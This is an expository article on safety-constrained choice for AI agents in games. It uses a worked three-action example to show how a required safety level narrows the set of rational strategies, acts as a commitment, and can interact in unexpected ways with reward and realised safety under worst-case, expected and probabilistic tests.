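# Safety-constrained choice for AI agents in games: how a required safety level limits which actions are rational

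## Games, rational actions and the safety aspiration level

In safety-constrained choice, an agent pursues a reward but may use only strategies that keep some measure of safety at or above a fixed minimum. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver parcels fast without running into other robots, and a poker program should win money from a careless player without playing in a way that a careful player could exploit. In both examples, the outcome depends on what others do as well as on the agent. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices.

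AI agents increasingly face such choices. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list tasks that groups of agents already perform, from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. They warn that developers still test these systems in isolation, and that agents faithful to their owners can still come into conflict when the owners want different things. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that turns AI safety risks into small games, finds that most existing safety tests also examine agents in isolation.

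### Players, actions and beliefs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. We need to follow only one player, the agent. Here a is an action of the agent, b is the combination of actions chosen by all the other players, and u(a, b) is the agent's payoff. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

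| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy m assigns probability m(a) to each action a, and its payoff against b is the weighted average U(m, b) = Σ m(a) · u(a, b). Randomising helps when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose opponent can guess the next move loses every round.

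The agent usually does not know b in advance. Its belief p gives each possible b a probability p(b), and a best response to p is a strategy m with the highest expected payoff, U(m, p) = Σ p(b) · U(m, b). On the standard view, rationality requires only that the agent play a best response to its belief. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that other people's acts, like natural disasters, are facts about an uncertain world, and that a player needs only degrees of belief about them.

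Some actions are bad under any belief. A strategy m strictly dominates an action a if U(m, b) > u(a, b) for every b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, since it earns Ann 4 instead of 3 if Bob cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. By a standard lemma, an action is strictly dominated if and only if it is not a best response to any belief. So an agent that only maximises its own payoff never cooperates here, whatever it believes about Bob. The lemma assumes that Ann takes Bob's choice to be independent of hers. If she believes that he will match whatever she does, cooperating can be rational.

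A belief can itself be unreasonable. Suppose Ann has an action z that pays 4 if Bob replies with r and nothing otherwise. Playing z is a best response to the belief that Bob will choose r. But if r is strictly dominated for Bob, a rational Bob never plays it, and once Ann works this out she has no reason left to play z. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed in 1984 to call an action rationalizable if it survives this kind of reasoning: a is a best response to some p, and p gives weight only to actions that are rationalizable for the others. In a finite game one finds these actions by deleting the strictly dominated ones, then deleting those that have become dominated in the smaller game, and so on until nothing more goes. (With three or more players, the two descriptions agree only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.)

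Nash equilibrium is a stricter condition than rational action. It is a combination of strategies (m\*, n\*), where n\* is what the others play, in which everyone's strategy is a best response to what the rest actually do. For the agent, this means U(m\*, n\*) ≥ U(m, n\*) for every m. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria. But if Ann chooses high because she expects Bob to choose high, and Bob chooses low because he expects Ann to choose low, they get nothing although each acted rationally. Equilibrium requires the players' beliefs to be correct as well as reasonable, which is a demanding requirement for an agent that meets unfamiliar opponents.

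### Reward, safety payoff and τ

Up to here the agent has had one payoff. Safety-constrained choice gives it two: the reward r(a, b), which it tries to make large, and the safety payoff s(a, b), which only has to be large enough. R and S stand for the averages of r and s when the agent randomises. The safety aspiration level, written τ, is the chosen minimum for the safety payoff. The safe set contains the strategies that meet it. If they must do so whatever the others play, then

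Safe(τ) = { m : S(m, b) ≥ τ for every b }.

The constrained best response to a belief p is the strategy in the safe set with the highest expected reward:

maximise R(m, p) = Σ p(b) · R(m, b) over all m in Safe(τ).

Maximising still goes on, then, but over a smaller set, and the set generally shrinks as τ rises.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, used a rule of this form for the case where reward and safety payoff are the same quantity. They were concerned that a program that models its opponent and plays a best response to the model can do badly if the opponent is more complicated than the model allows. If r\* is the most the agent can guarantee itself, their rule permits any strategy whose expected payoff is at least r\* − ε against any opponent, so τ = r\* − ε in the notation above. The agent then picks the permitted strategy that does best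 against the modelled opponent. Raising ε from zero expands the permitted set from only the strategies that guarantee r\* to, eventually, all strategies.

The rule was tested in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and r\* is 0. If the model predicts rock every time, the unconstrained best response is always paper, which earns 1 per round if the prediction is right and loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors. With τ at −1/3, the constrained best response is paper two times in three and rock one time in three. This earns an average of 2/3 per round against rock and loses an average of at most 1/3 against any other play. A reward maximiser with the same belief would never play rock, since it can only tie with the predicted move, but the constrained agent includes it because it beats scissors, which would beat paper.

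A designer cannot set τ as high as they like. A player's security level, or maximin value, is the highest payoff they can guarantee whatever the others do, or v = max over m of min over b of U(m, b). A strategy that achieves it is a maximin strategy. If safety means the agent's own payoff, and the agent must meet τ against every play, then any τ above v leaves the safe set empty. Safety engineering has a similar limit. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) models an AI system and a person as players in a game where the system must avoid a set of failure states. From some starting points, the worst allowable human behaviour leads to failure no matter what the system does. The remaining starting points form the largest safe set any design could achieve.

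### Whose safety?

The literature uses the word "safety" for two different things. In one usage, it means a guaranteed minimum for the agent's own payoff. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, defines the safety level of a strategy as the lowest expected payoff it can give the player who uses it, whatever the others do. He values this guarantee because it holds even if other agents break down or don't play the equilibrium that theory prescribes for them. McCracken and Bowling belong to the same tradition.

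In the other usage, safety is a measure of harm separate from the reward. This is the normal meaning in safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under restrictions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual set-up as a reward function, a separate cost function, and a threshold ξ that the cost must not exceed. The agent looks for the policy, a rule for acting in every situation, with the highest expected reward among those that respect the threshold. Keeping the cost at or below ξ is the same as keeping its negative at or above −ξ, so this fits the definitions above with s as minus the cost and τ = −ξ. The cost often represents harm to others, such as toxic text from a language model, but *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must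 reach a charger without using more energy than its battery holds.

The two usages can require opposite actions, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. If Ann's safety payoff is her own payoff, with τ = 1 and no assumption about Bob, she must defect, because any probability of cooperating lowers her guaranteed payoff below 1. If her safety payoff is instead Bob's payoff, with τ = 3, she must cooperate, because any probability of defecting could leave Bob with less than 3. Cooperating is then her constrained best response under every belief, although it is strictly dominated in terms of reward. Calling an agent "safe" without naming the safety payoff therefore tells a reader very little.

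### Three ways to test the level

The outcome of a game is uncertain, so it also matters how strictly the agent must meet τ.

- **Worst-case requirement:** S(m, b) must be at least τ for every b that the others might choose.
- **Expected requirement:** the average under the agent's belief, Σ p(b) · S(m, b), must be at least τ.
- **Probabilistic requirement:** the safety payoff must come out at τ or above with at least a stated probability, say 95%.

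Suppose a strategy yields a safety payoff of 10 against nine opponents in ten and −50 against the tenth, for an average of 4. If the safety aspiration level τ is 0, the strategy passes the expected test. It fails the probabilistic test at 95% because it meets τ against only 90% of opponents, and it fails the worst-case test because its lowest payoff is −50.

Even the worst-case test does not limit how badly a single round can go, because it averages over the agent's own randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often guarantees an expected payoff of 0, yet the player still loses one round in three on average. The expected test is looser still. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this test and notes that a limit on expected cost does not mean that every run stays within the limit. The paper also proves that its guarantee holds "with high probability",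 which means that training will probably produce only policies whose average cost is acceptable. Readers could easily mistake this for a promise about individual runs.

To keep the probability of ever entering an unsafe state no higher than δ, it is enough for an agent to keep the expected number of unsafe steps no higher than δ, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that expected number. Wachi and colleagues report this inequality as a common workaround for a constraint that is hard to handle directly, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same principle for humanoid and aerial robots. The workaround can reject behavior that meets the original limit. A robot with a 1% chance of straying into a forbidden area and staying there for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5, so it would fail a limit of 0.05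 even though its probability of entering the area is only 0.01.

### Maximin and aspiration levels

The idea of a guaranteed payoff goes back to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on the theory of parlour games. It considers two players, one of whom wins what the other loses. If the second player knew the first player's choice, which the rules forbid, he would pick the reply that leaves the first player with the least. The first player should therefore choose the action whose worst result is best, which guarantees him at least that much. The second player can use the same reasoning to limit how much he might have to concede. When each player picks a single action, these two amounts may differ. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player can secure only −1, and the second can hold him only to 1. Von Neumann let the players choose their actions at random, with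 probabilities they set themselves, and proved the minimax theorem, which states that the two amounts are then always equal (both are 0 in rock-paper-scissors).

Critics have found the minimax solution too defensive, since it gives the best one can do in the worst case (Kjeldsen, 2001, *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). They have a point. In the programming tournament from which McCracken and Bowling took their opponents, the player that chose at random could neither lose nor win on average against anybody, and it came 20th out of 25.

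The term "aspiration level" comes from psychology. The economist Herbert Simon borrowed it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he argued that people in complicated situations show no sign of doing the calculations that maximising requires. He proposed that they instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and he called the boundary between the two the aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept any offer of $15,000 or more. Simon extended this to choices with several payoffs at once, each with its own minimum. He noted that if these payoffs are the possible results of one action, the minimum becomes a guaranteed payoff, as in von Neumann's work, and he called this "also an aspiration level concept".

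A constrained best response applies Simon's proposal to safety, which need only be good enough, like the house price in his example, but it still maximises reward. Some designs for AI agents, including those in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, drop this maximising too. A safety minimum also differs from Simon's aspiration levels in how it should adjust. He expected them to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. That is sensible for a house seller, but a safety minimum that fell whenever it became hard to meet would give little protection.

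"Safety aspiration level" is not a standard term, and writers on the subject use several others. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) borrows the term "risk capital" from finance for the amount an agent can safely risk on a partner's goodwill.

| Term | Source | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level | Tennenholtz | The agent's own guaranteed payoff |
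| ε-safety | McCracken and Bowling | How far the agent's own payoff may fall below its guarantee |
| Risk capital | Roman and colleagues | The loss an agent can afford to risk |
| Safety threshold | Wachi and colleagues | A ceiling on a separate cost |
| Safety margin | *Human-AI Safety* | Closeness to failure, which must not fall below zero |
| Aspiration level | Simon | The minimum for any payoff, guaranteed or not |

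Tennenholtz's term, "safety level", is the most likely to cause confusion. It is a property of a strategy, calculated from the game, whereas τ is a number that somebody has to choose.

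## A small game worked through at every safety level

The invented game below is small enough to solve by hand, which makes the effect of the safety aspiration level τ easy to see. The agent chooses Bold, Middle or Cautious, and an opponent simultaneously chooses L or R. Each cell lists the agent's reward, the agent's safety payoff and the opponent's payoff, in that order.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
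| **Bold** | 10 / 8 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| **Middle** | 6 / 6 / 3 | 5 / 4 / 1 |
| **Cautious** | 3 / 5 / 3 | 3 / 5 / 1 |

The opponent cares only about the third number, so it wants to answer Bold with R and the other two actions with L. The agent's safety payoff has to meet τ in the worst case. When the agent randomises, this requirement applies to the average safety payoff of its mix.

### Play without a safety requirement

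An agent that cares only about reward never plays Cautious. Cautious earns 3 whatever the opponent does, while Middle earns 6 against L and 5 against R, so Middle strictly dominates Cautious.

The best responses among the remaining actions form a cycle. Against L, the agent prefers Bold (a payoff of 10 instead of 6). Against Bold, the opponent prefers R (2 instead of 1). Against R, the agent prefers Middle (5 instead of 4), and against Middle, the opponent prefers L (3 instead of 1), which brings the agent back to Bold. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, so both players have to randomise.

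A player will randomise only between actions that earn the same. Let x be the probability of Bold, with Middle taking the rest, and let q be the probability of L. The opponent's expected payoffs are

L: 1·x + 3·(1 − x) = 3 − 2x
R: 2·x + 1·(1 − x) = 1 + x

and these are equal when x = 2/3. The agent's expected rewards are

Bold: 10·q + 4·(1 − q) = 4 + 6q
Middle: 6·q + 5·(1 − q) = 5 + q

and these are equal when q = 1/5. In the only equilibrium, then, the agent plays Bold two times in three, the opponent plays L one time in five, and the agent earns 5.2. Its safety payoff averages 1.6 when it plays Bold and 4.4 when it plays Middle, or about 2.53 overall.

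If the agent plays Bold with probability x < 2/3, the opponent is strictly better off playing L, which is also the reply the agent prefers.

### Solving the game for each τ

Suppose now that the agent must meet τ and that both players know it. Let y and z be the probabilities of Middle and Cautious. The agent's average safety payoff is 8x + 6y + 5z against L and 4y + 5z against R. The second sum is never larger than the first, so R is always the worst case, and

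Safe(τ) = all mixes with 4y + 5z ≥ τ.

**When τ is below 4/3**, the equilibrium does not change. In equilibrium, the agent plays Middle with probability 1/3. This mix has a worst-case safety payoff of 4/3, so it is still allowed. The agent may also play Bold with probability above 2/3. It would do so if it expected L, but the opponent would then switch to R, so the cycle of best responses remains.

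**From just above 4/3 to 4.** The agent now has to shift some probability away from Bold. If it expects L, each unit of probability moved from Bold to Middle lowers reward by 4 and raises worst-case safety by 4, so the agent loses 1 unit of reward per unit of safety. Moving it to Cautious instead lowers reward by 7 and raises safety by 5, a loss of 1.4 per unit of safety. The agent therefore plays Middle with probability τ/4, just enough to meet the required level, and Bold with probability 1 − τ/4.

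The result is similar under other beliefs. If the agent expects L with probability q, the reward it gives up per unit of safety is (5q − 1)/4 through Middle and (1 + 6q)/5 through Cautious, and the first is lower for every q. If q is below 1/5, Middle earns more than Bold, so the agent plays only Middle. The agent therefore never plays Bold with probability above 1 − τ/4, whatever it believes. When τ exceeds 4/3, this limit is below 2/3, so the opponent plays L. The agent's reward is then 10(1 − τ/4) + 6(τ/4) = 10 − τ. Its realised safety, the average safety payoff against the opponent's actual play, is 8(1 − τ/4) + 6(τ/4) = 8 − τ/2.

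**From 4 to 5.** At τ = 4 the agent has stopped playing Bold. Above 4, even Middle is too risky by itself, so the agent has to mix it with Cautious. If it plays Middle with probability y, its worst-case safety payoff is 4y + 5(1 − y) = 5 − y, so it plays Middle with probability 5 − τ and Cautious with probability τ − 4. Mixing Bold with Cautious could also reach the required level, but earns less under every belief. The opponent still plays L. Reward is 6(5 − τ) + 3(τ − 4) = 18 − 3τ, and realised safety is 6(5 − τ) + 5(τ − 4) = 10 − τ.

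**Above 5.** The safe set is empty, because 5 is the most safety the agent can guarantee.

| τ | Agent plays | Opponent plays | Reward | Realised safety | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 4/3 | Bold 2/3, Middle 1/3 | L 1/5, R 4/5 | 5.2 | 2.53 | 1.67 |
| Just above 4/3 to 4 | Bold 1 − τ/4, Middle τ/4 | L | 10 − τ | 8 − τ/2 | 1 + τ/2 |
| τ = 2 | Bold 1/2, Middle 1/2 | L | 8 | 7 | 2 |
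| τ = 4 | Middle | L | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | Middle 5 − τ, Cautious τ − 4 | L | 18 − 3τ | 10 − τ | 3 |
| τ = 4.5 | Middle 1/2, Cautious 1/2 | L | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| τ = 5 | Cautious | L | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Above 5 | Nothing qualifies | | | | |

(At exactly 4/3 the opponent is indifferent between L and R when the agent plays as much Bold as it may, and there are many equilibria, with rewards from 5.2 to about 8.67.)

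A designer could easily choose a level in the last row by mistake. A τ of 5.5 is below the safety payoffs of 6 and 8 in the payoff table, but the agent gets those payoffs only if the opponent chooses L. The rule "maximise reward over the safe set" doesn't specify a strategy when the set is empty, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the agent should then play its safest strategy, refuse to play, or ask for a lower safety level.

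### How a dominated action becomes the only rational one

The safety constraint removes options. Always playing Bold fails at any τ above 0, and always playing Middle fails above 4. Removing options can also make a previously irrational action rational. Without a constraint, no belief about the opponent could justify Cautious. When τ is between 4 and 5, every constrained best response includes Cautious, and at τ = 5 it is the only option left. This change is possible because dominance compares an action with its alternatives, and at τ = 5 the alternatives that beat Cautious are no longer allowed.

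Anyone analysing such a game therefore has to apply the safety constraint before deleting strictly dominated actions. Game theorists routinely simplify a game by deleting these actions first. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, assume, plausibly in their view, that players will play the smaller game just as they would have played the larger one. That is reasonable for pure reward maximisers. But an analyst who deleted Cautious and then imposed τ = 4.5 would conclude that the agent has no safe strategy, when in fact it can mix Middle and Cautious equally.

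Randomising can also increase the agent's reward. If the agent must pick a single action, any τ above 0 rules out Bold. The agent then plays Middle at every level up to 4, earning 6, and Cautious above 4, earning 3. At τ = 2, randomising earns it 2 more units of reward than picking a single action.

### What each player has to know

The solution above relied on the opponent working out what the agent would do. According to Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), such reasoning requires common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff under some belief about the others. Common knowledge means that all players know this, all know that all know it, and so on. Bernheim also assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, though he noted that the theory can do without this.

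In the unconstrained game, Bold is justified if the agent expects L. The opponent might choose L because it expects Middle, expect Middle because it thinks the agent expects R, and think that because R is the best response to Bold. This chain of beliefs returns to Bold without any error in reasoning, so Bold, Middle, L and R are all rationalizable. Bernheim illustrated his definition with a similar cycle. Both players can therefore be fully rational when the agent plays Bold and the opponent plays R, even though this outcome is not an equilibrium. Pearce (1984) also pointed out, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, that rational play need not be an equilibrium. Bernheim thought the abundance of rationalizable strategies was a severe problem for a theory meant to predict behavior.

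A known safety level above 4/3 breaks the cycle. At τ = 2, the elimination goes as follows:

1. Start from the agent's safe set, the mixes with 4y + 5z ≥ 2. Delete every mix that is not a constrained best response to some belief. This leaves mixes of Bold and Middle in which Bold has a probability of at most 1/2.
2. Against any of these, L pays the opponent at least 2 and R pays at most 1.5. Delete R.
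3. Against L, the agent's best remaining strategy is to play Bold and Middle equally often. Delete the rest.

One strategy is left for each player. The procedure is the ordinary one, except that it starts from a restricted set of mixes instead of all of them. Bernheim considered a similar restriction. To rule out choices that make sense only if a player is certain about an opponent, he required every player to give each action at least some small probability, and assumed that these restrictions were also common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a safety level, which instead limits the probability of risky actions. His existence result also applies. It guarantees that some strategies survive the elimination if the strategy sets are compact (here, closed and bounded) and payoffs are continuous. Both conditions hold in this game for every τ up to 5.

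The example needs less than full common knowledge. Step 2 requires the opponent to know the agent's payoffs and τ, and to know that the agent maximises reward within its limits. Step 3 requires the agent to know that the opponent knows this, and the example requires no further levels of knowledge.

At higher safety levels, the players need to know even less about each other. At τ = 1.5, the agent can still play 70% Bold and 30% Cautious, and the opponent's best reply to that mix is R, which pays 1.7 against 1.6 for L. No sensible reward maximiser would choose this mix, but an opponent that knew only about the constraint could not rule it out. The safe set allows Bold with probability at most 1 − τ/5, which falls below 2/3 once τ passes 5/3. Above that level, the opponent can choose L from the constraint alone, without knowing the agent's goals or intelligence. This could be an advantage for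 AI agents, since an outsider may find it easier to check what a system is prevented from doing than what it is trying to achieve. From τ = 4 upwards, the agent's best strategy is the same whatever it believes about the opponent.

The analysis so far assumes that players reason their way to a choice. Many AI agents instead learn by repetition, and may reach a different outcome. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, constructed learning algorithms that settle on outcomes made up entirely of strictly dominated actions. These algorithms still pass the standard "no-regret" test, meaning that they do about as well over time as the best single action would have done in hindsight. This can't happen to the opponent in this example because it has too few actions. Once τ is above 5/3, L gives the opponent a higher payoff than R against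 every safe mix, so each play of R adds to its regret, and an opponent that passes the test must end up playing L almost all the time.

### Why a known constraint can raise the agent's own reward

Surprisingly, the agent earns more with fewer options in the second and third rows of the table. At τ = 2, it earns 8 instead of 5.2. It earns more than an unconstrained agent at every safety level from just above 4/3 up to about 4.27.

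This happens because the constraint works as a commitment. The opponent would play L against an agent that played Middle, but an unconstrained agent that expected L would play Bold, leaving the opponent with a payoff of 1. The agent therefore cannot credibly promise restraint. A constraint that limits Bold makes its restraint credible, and both players gain. At τ = 2, the opponent's payoff rises from 1.67 to 2.

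*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of this effect. In its example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. This only worsens one of his own options, but the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes commitments, threats and promises in general as moves by which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of their own payoffs. In one of the book's small games, a player gets 2 without a commitment. If he attaches a penalty of 5 to one of his two actions, the other player switches and he gets 5 without incurring the penalty. A safety constraint goes further by deleting strategies, which amounts to attaching an unlimited penalty to them.

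The effect depends on the players sharing some interests. Schelling observed that in a game of pure conflict between rational, fully informed players, moving first is never an advantage. Others can even exploit a player they know to be cautious, as when road users cut in front of a car they know will brake.

Economists call a player who commits first a Stackelberg leader. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) illustrates that the leader may gain even by giving up an action that would be best against every reply. The leader may gain still more by committing to a particular random mix of actions. In this section's game, the best single action to commit to is Middle, which earns 6. The best mix uses Bold just under two-thirds of the time and earns almost 8.67, which is what the agent gets when τ is just above 4/3.

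That level would be a poor choice in practice because the opponent is almost indifferent between L and R. It gains only 3τ/4 − 1 by playing L, which is 0.005 at τ = 1.34. If a small misjudgement leads it to play R instead, the agent's reward drops to about 4.3. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the leader's best commitment is almost surely either a single action or a mix that is unstable in this way. A higher τ gives the opponent a stronger reason to play L. Each extra unit of τ lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises the opponent's loss from switching to R by 0.75, so that loss is 0.5 at τ = 2 and 2 at τ = 4.

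A commitment can also lower the agent's payoff. A τ of 5 leaves the agent with 3, well below the 5.2 it earned without any constraint. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that a leader who may commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the original game, but that leader chooses the commitment for its effect on her own payoff, whereas a designer chooses τ for safety.

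*The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) has a model closer to a safety constraint, in which the leader publicly rules out some of her options and then both players choose at once. She can end up below the lowest payoff she might have had without commitment, unless the available restrictions divide her options into separate intervals. For example, suppose a firm must promise either to produce between 1/8 and 1/3 of a unit or to stay outside that range. In one equilibrium, it makes the first promise and earns about 0.08, although it would have earned about 0.12 with no promises at all. It avoids the second promise because its rival would then expect it to produce only 1/8 and would respond by producing a lot. The agent's gain from a restriction therefore depends on which of its remaining options the opponent expects it to choose.

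### When the opponent does not know

The gain in reward vanishes when the opponent is unaware of the constraint, as it should if the gain comes from commitment. Suppose τ is 4 but the opponent believes it faces an ordinary reward maximiser, and so keeps playing L one time in five. The agent plays Middle and earns 6 × 1/5 + 5 × 4/5 = 5.2, the same as it earned without a constraint. If the opponent knew about the constraint, the agent would earn 6.

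Schelling called a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. In this game, the surrender does not reduce the agent's reward up to τ = 4, because Bold and Middle earn the same against this opponent. Beyond 4, the agent has to use Cautious, and its reward falls to 14 − 2.2τ. At τ = 4.5 that is 4.1, compared with 4.5 if the opponent knew about the constraint.

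The opponent has to see the constraint and also believe that it will hold. With τ at 4 and the opponent playing L, the agent's owner could gain 4 by lifting the constraint at the last moment and letting the agent play Bold, and the opponent would lose 2. Schelling saw the same weakness in his buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to call it off. One of his remedies was to bargain through an agent whose instructions are hard to change, and to make sure the other party can see that they are.

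AI agents might fill that role well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) argues that restrictions built into an AI can serve as commitment devices for its user, even if the counterparty has signed nothing. Proof of these restrictions is still missing. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires an agent to publish an "Agent Card" with its identity, provider, version and capabilities, but the paper notes that the card does not yet certify how the agent's behaviour is constrained.

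Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of committing first. If the second player is already sure which commitment the first will make, it will attribute any contrary signal to noise and ignore it. The first player then gains nothing by making a commitment that it would not otherwise have wanted.

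The result is less damaging than it sounds. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that it depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game, with signals of varying quality, and found no support for his result among experienced players. His argument also assumes that the first player chooses its commitment afresh each game and that the second must infer the choice. This describes an owner who sets τ privately before each game. The argument is much weaker if a law or a developer's published policy fixes one τ for every game, because the opponent then has nothing to infer.

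### How a higher level can make the outcome less safe

In this game, once the required safety level τ is above 4/3, raising it further lowers both the agent's reward and its realised safety, although one would expect a stricter level to trade reward for safety. As τ rises from 1.5 to 5, the reward falls from 8.5 to 3 and the realised safety falls from 7.25 to 5.

The first increase in τ, past 4/3, moves the opponent to L and lifts realised safety from 2.53 to more than 7. Further increases bring no more gain from the opponent's behaviour. Against L, Bold is both the safest and the most rewarding action, with a safety payoff of 8 compared with 6 for Middle and 5 for Cautious. A higher τ forces the agent away from Bold to guard against R, which the opponent no longer plays.

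A higher safety level protects the agent if the opponent chooses R after all, through error or malice. In that case, the agent at τ = 1.5 gets an average safety payoff of 1.5, while the agent at τ = 5 still gets 5. Whether this protection is worth what the agent gives up for it depends on how likely R is. With these numbers, Cautious gives more safety on average only if the opponent plays R at least 39% of the time. A worst-case test ignores that probability, so an agent that follows it will look needlessly timid when it has good reason to expect L.

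## When safety is judged by the agent's beliefs

Expected and probabilistic requirements avoid this excessive caution by using the agent's belief about the opponent. This helps if the belief is right and otherwise causes harm.

### One game under three tests

This example again uses the game from the previous section, with the safety aspiration level τ at 4, and q is the probability that the agent assigns to L. Bold has a safety payoff of 8 against L and 0 against R, Middle has 6 and 4, and Cautious always has 5.

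| | Expected reward | Expected safety | Probability that safety is at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 4 + 6q | 8q | q |
| **Middle** | 5 + q | 4 + 2q | 1 |
| **Cautious** | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that the agent must pick a single action. A reward maximiser plays Bold once q exceeds 0.2. The worst-case test never allows Bold. The expected test allows it from q = 0.5, where the expected safety payoff, 8q, reaches 4. A probabilistic test that requires a safety payoff of at least 4 with probability 0.9 allows it from q = 0.9. If the test rules out Bold, the agent plays Middle.

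By randomising, the agent can play a forbidden action some of the time. At q = 0.3, Bold has an expected safety of only 2.4, but Middle has 4.6, which is 0.6 above the required 4. If the agent plays Bold with probability x and Middle otherwise, the expected test requires 2.4x + 4.6(1 − x) ≥ 4, so x can be as high as 0.27. For any q below 0.5, the upper limit on x is q/(2 − 3q).

Under the probabilistic test, the agent falls short only if it draws Bold and the opponent plays R, so x(1 − q) must not exceed 0.1. The next table shows how often the agent plays Bold in its constrained best response; it plays Middle the rest of the time.

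| Belief q | No requirement | Worst-case | Expected | Probabilistic (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each belief-based test has a weakness. The probabilistic test accounts for how likely a failure is but not how severe. If Bold's safety payoff against R were −1,000 instead of 0, nothing in the last column would change, whereas the expected test would allow Bold by itself only once q reached about 0.996. The expected test lets good outcomes offset bad ones. If Bold's safety payoff against L were 80 instead of 8, Bold would pass at q = 0.05, even though it would fail 19 times in 20.

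### Wrong beliefs and opponents that adapt

An agent that believes q = 0.6 expects a safety payoff of 4.8 from Bold, so it plays Bold. If q is really 0.1, its safety payoff averages 0.8. The test can't reveal the error because it uses the same mistaken value of q as the rest of the agent's reasoning. Under the probabilistic test, an agent with this belief plays Bold a quarter of the time and falls below 4 in 22.5% of rounds instead of the permitted 10%. An agent under the worst-case test needs no belief about q; it plays Middle and averages 4.2.

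The opponent makes this kind of mistake likely. It prefers R whenever it expects the agent to play Bold more than two-thirds of the time, so if it can see what the agent does, a belief that justifies always playing Bold will soon become false.

If the agent's belief must be correct, the expected test leaves one equilibrium. The agent plays Bold with probability 2/3 and the opponent plays L with probability q = 4/9, the value at which the limit on Bold is exactly 2/3. The agent earns about 6.26 with an average safety payoff of 4, compared with 5.2 and 2.53 when it has no requirement. The agent plays the same mix with or without the requirement, and only the opponent's mix changes. Under the 90% probabilistic test, the opponent plays L 85% of the time, and the agent's reward and safety payoff rise to about 8.02 and 6.43.

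A designer shouldn't count on these gains. In both equilibria the opponent earns the same from L and R, so it has no reason to keep to these proportions. If it plays R more often, the agent's safety falls below the required level until the agent revises its belief.

### Value at risk and downside risk

Risk measures from finance can express such requirements by summarising an uncertain payoff in a single number. The value at risk at level α is the highest amount that the payoff reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Finance texts usually define it in terms of losses. Requiring a safety payoff of at least 4 with probability 0.9 is therefore the same as requiring a value at risk of at least 4 at the 10% level.

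Conditional value at risk is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it reflects how bad the failures are. At q = 0.9, Bold has a value at risk of 8 at the 10% level but a conditional value at risk of 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes is all zeros. With a floor of 4 on conditional value at risk, the agent can choose Bold by itself only if q is at least 0.95.

Downside risk is the average of max(0, τ − s)^d, where s is the safety payoff. With d = 1, this is the average amount by which the agent misses τ, and a higher d gives large misses more weight. Outcomes above τ count as zero, so they cannot make up for failures.

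The pessimistic risk measure is at the strict end. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines it as the highest value that a payoff is certain to reach. It is the value at risk with α set to zero. A floor on this measure is close to a worst-case requirement, except that what counts as possible still depends on the agent's beliefs. Bold would meet the floor for an agent that is certain of L.

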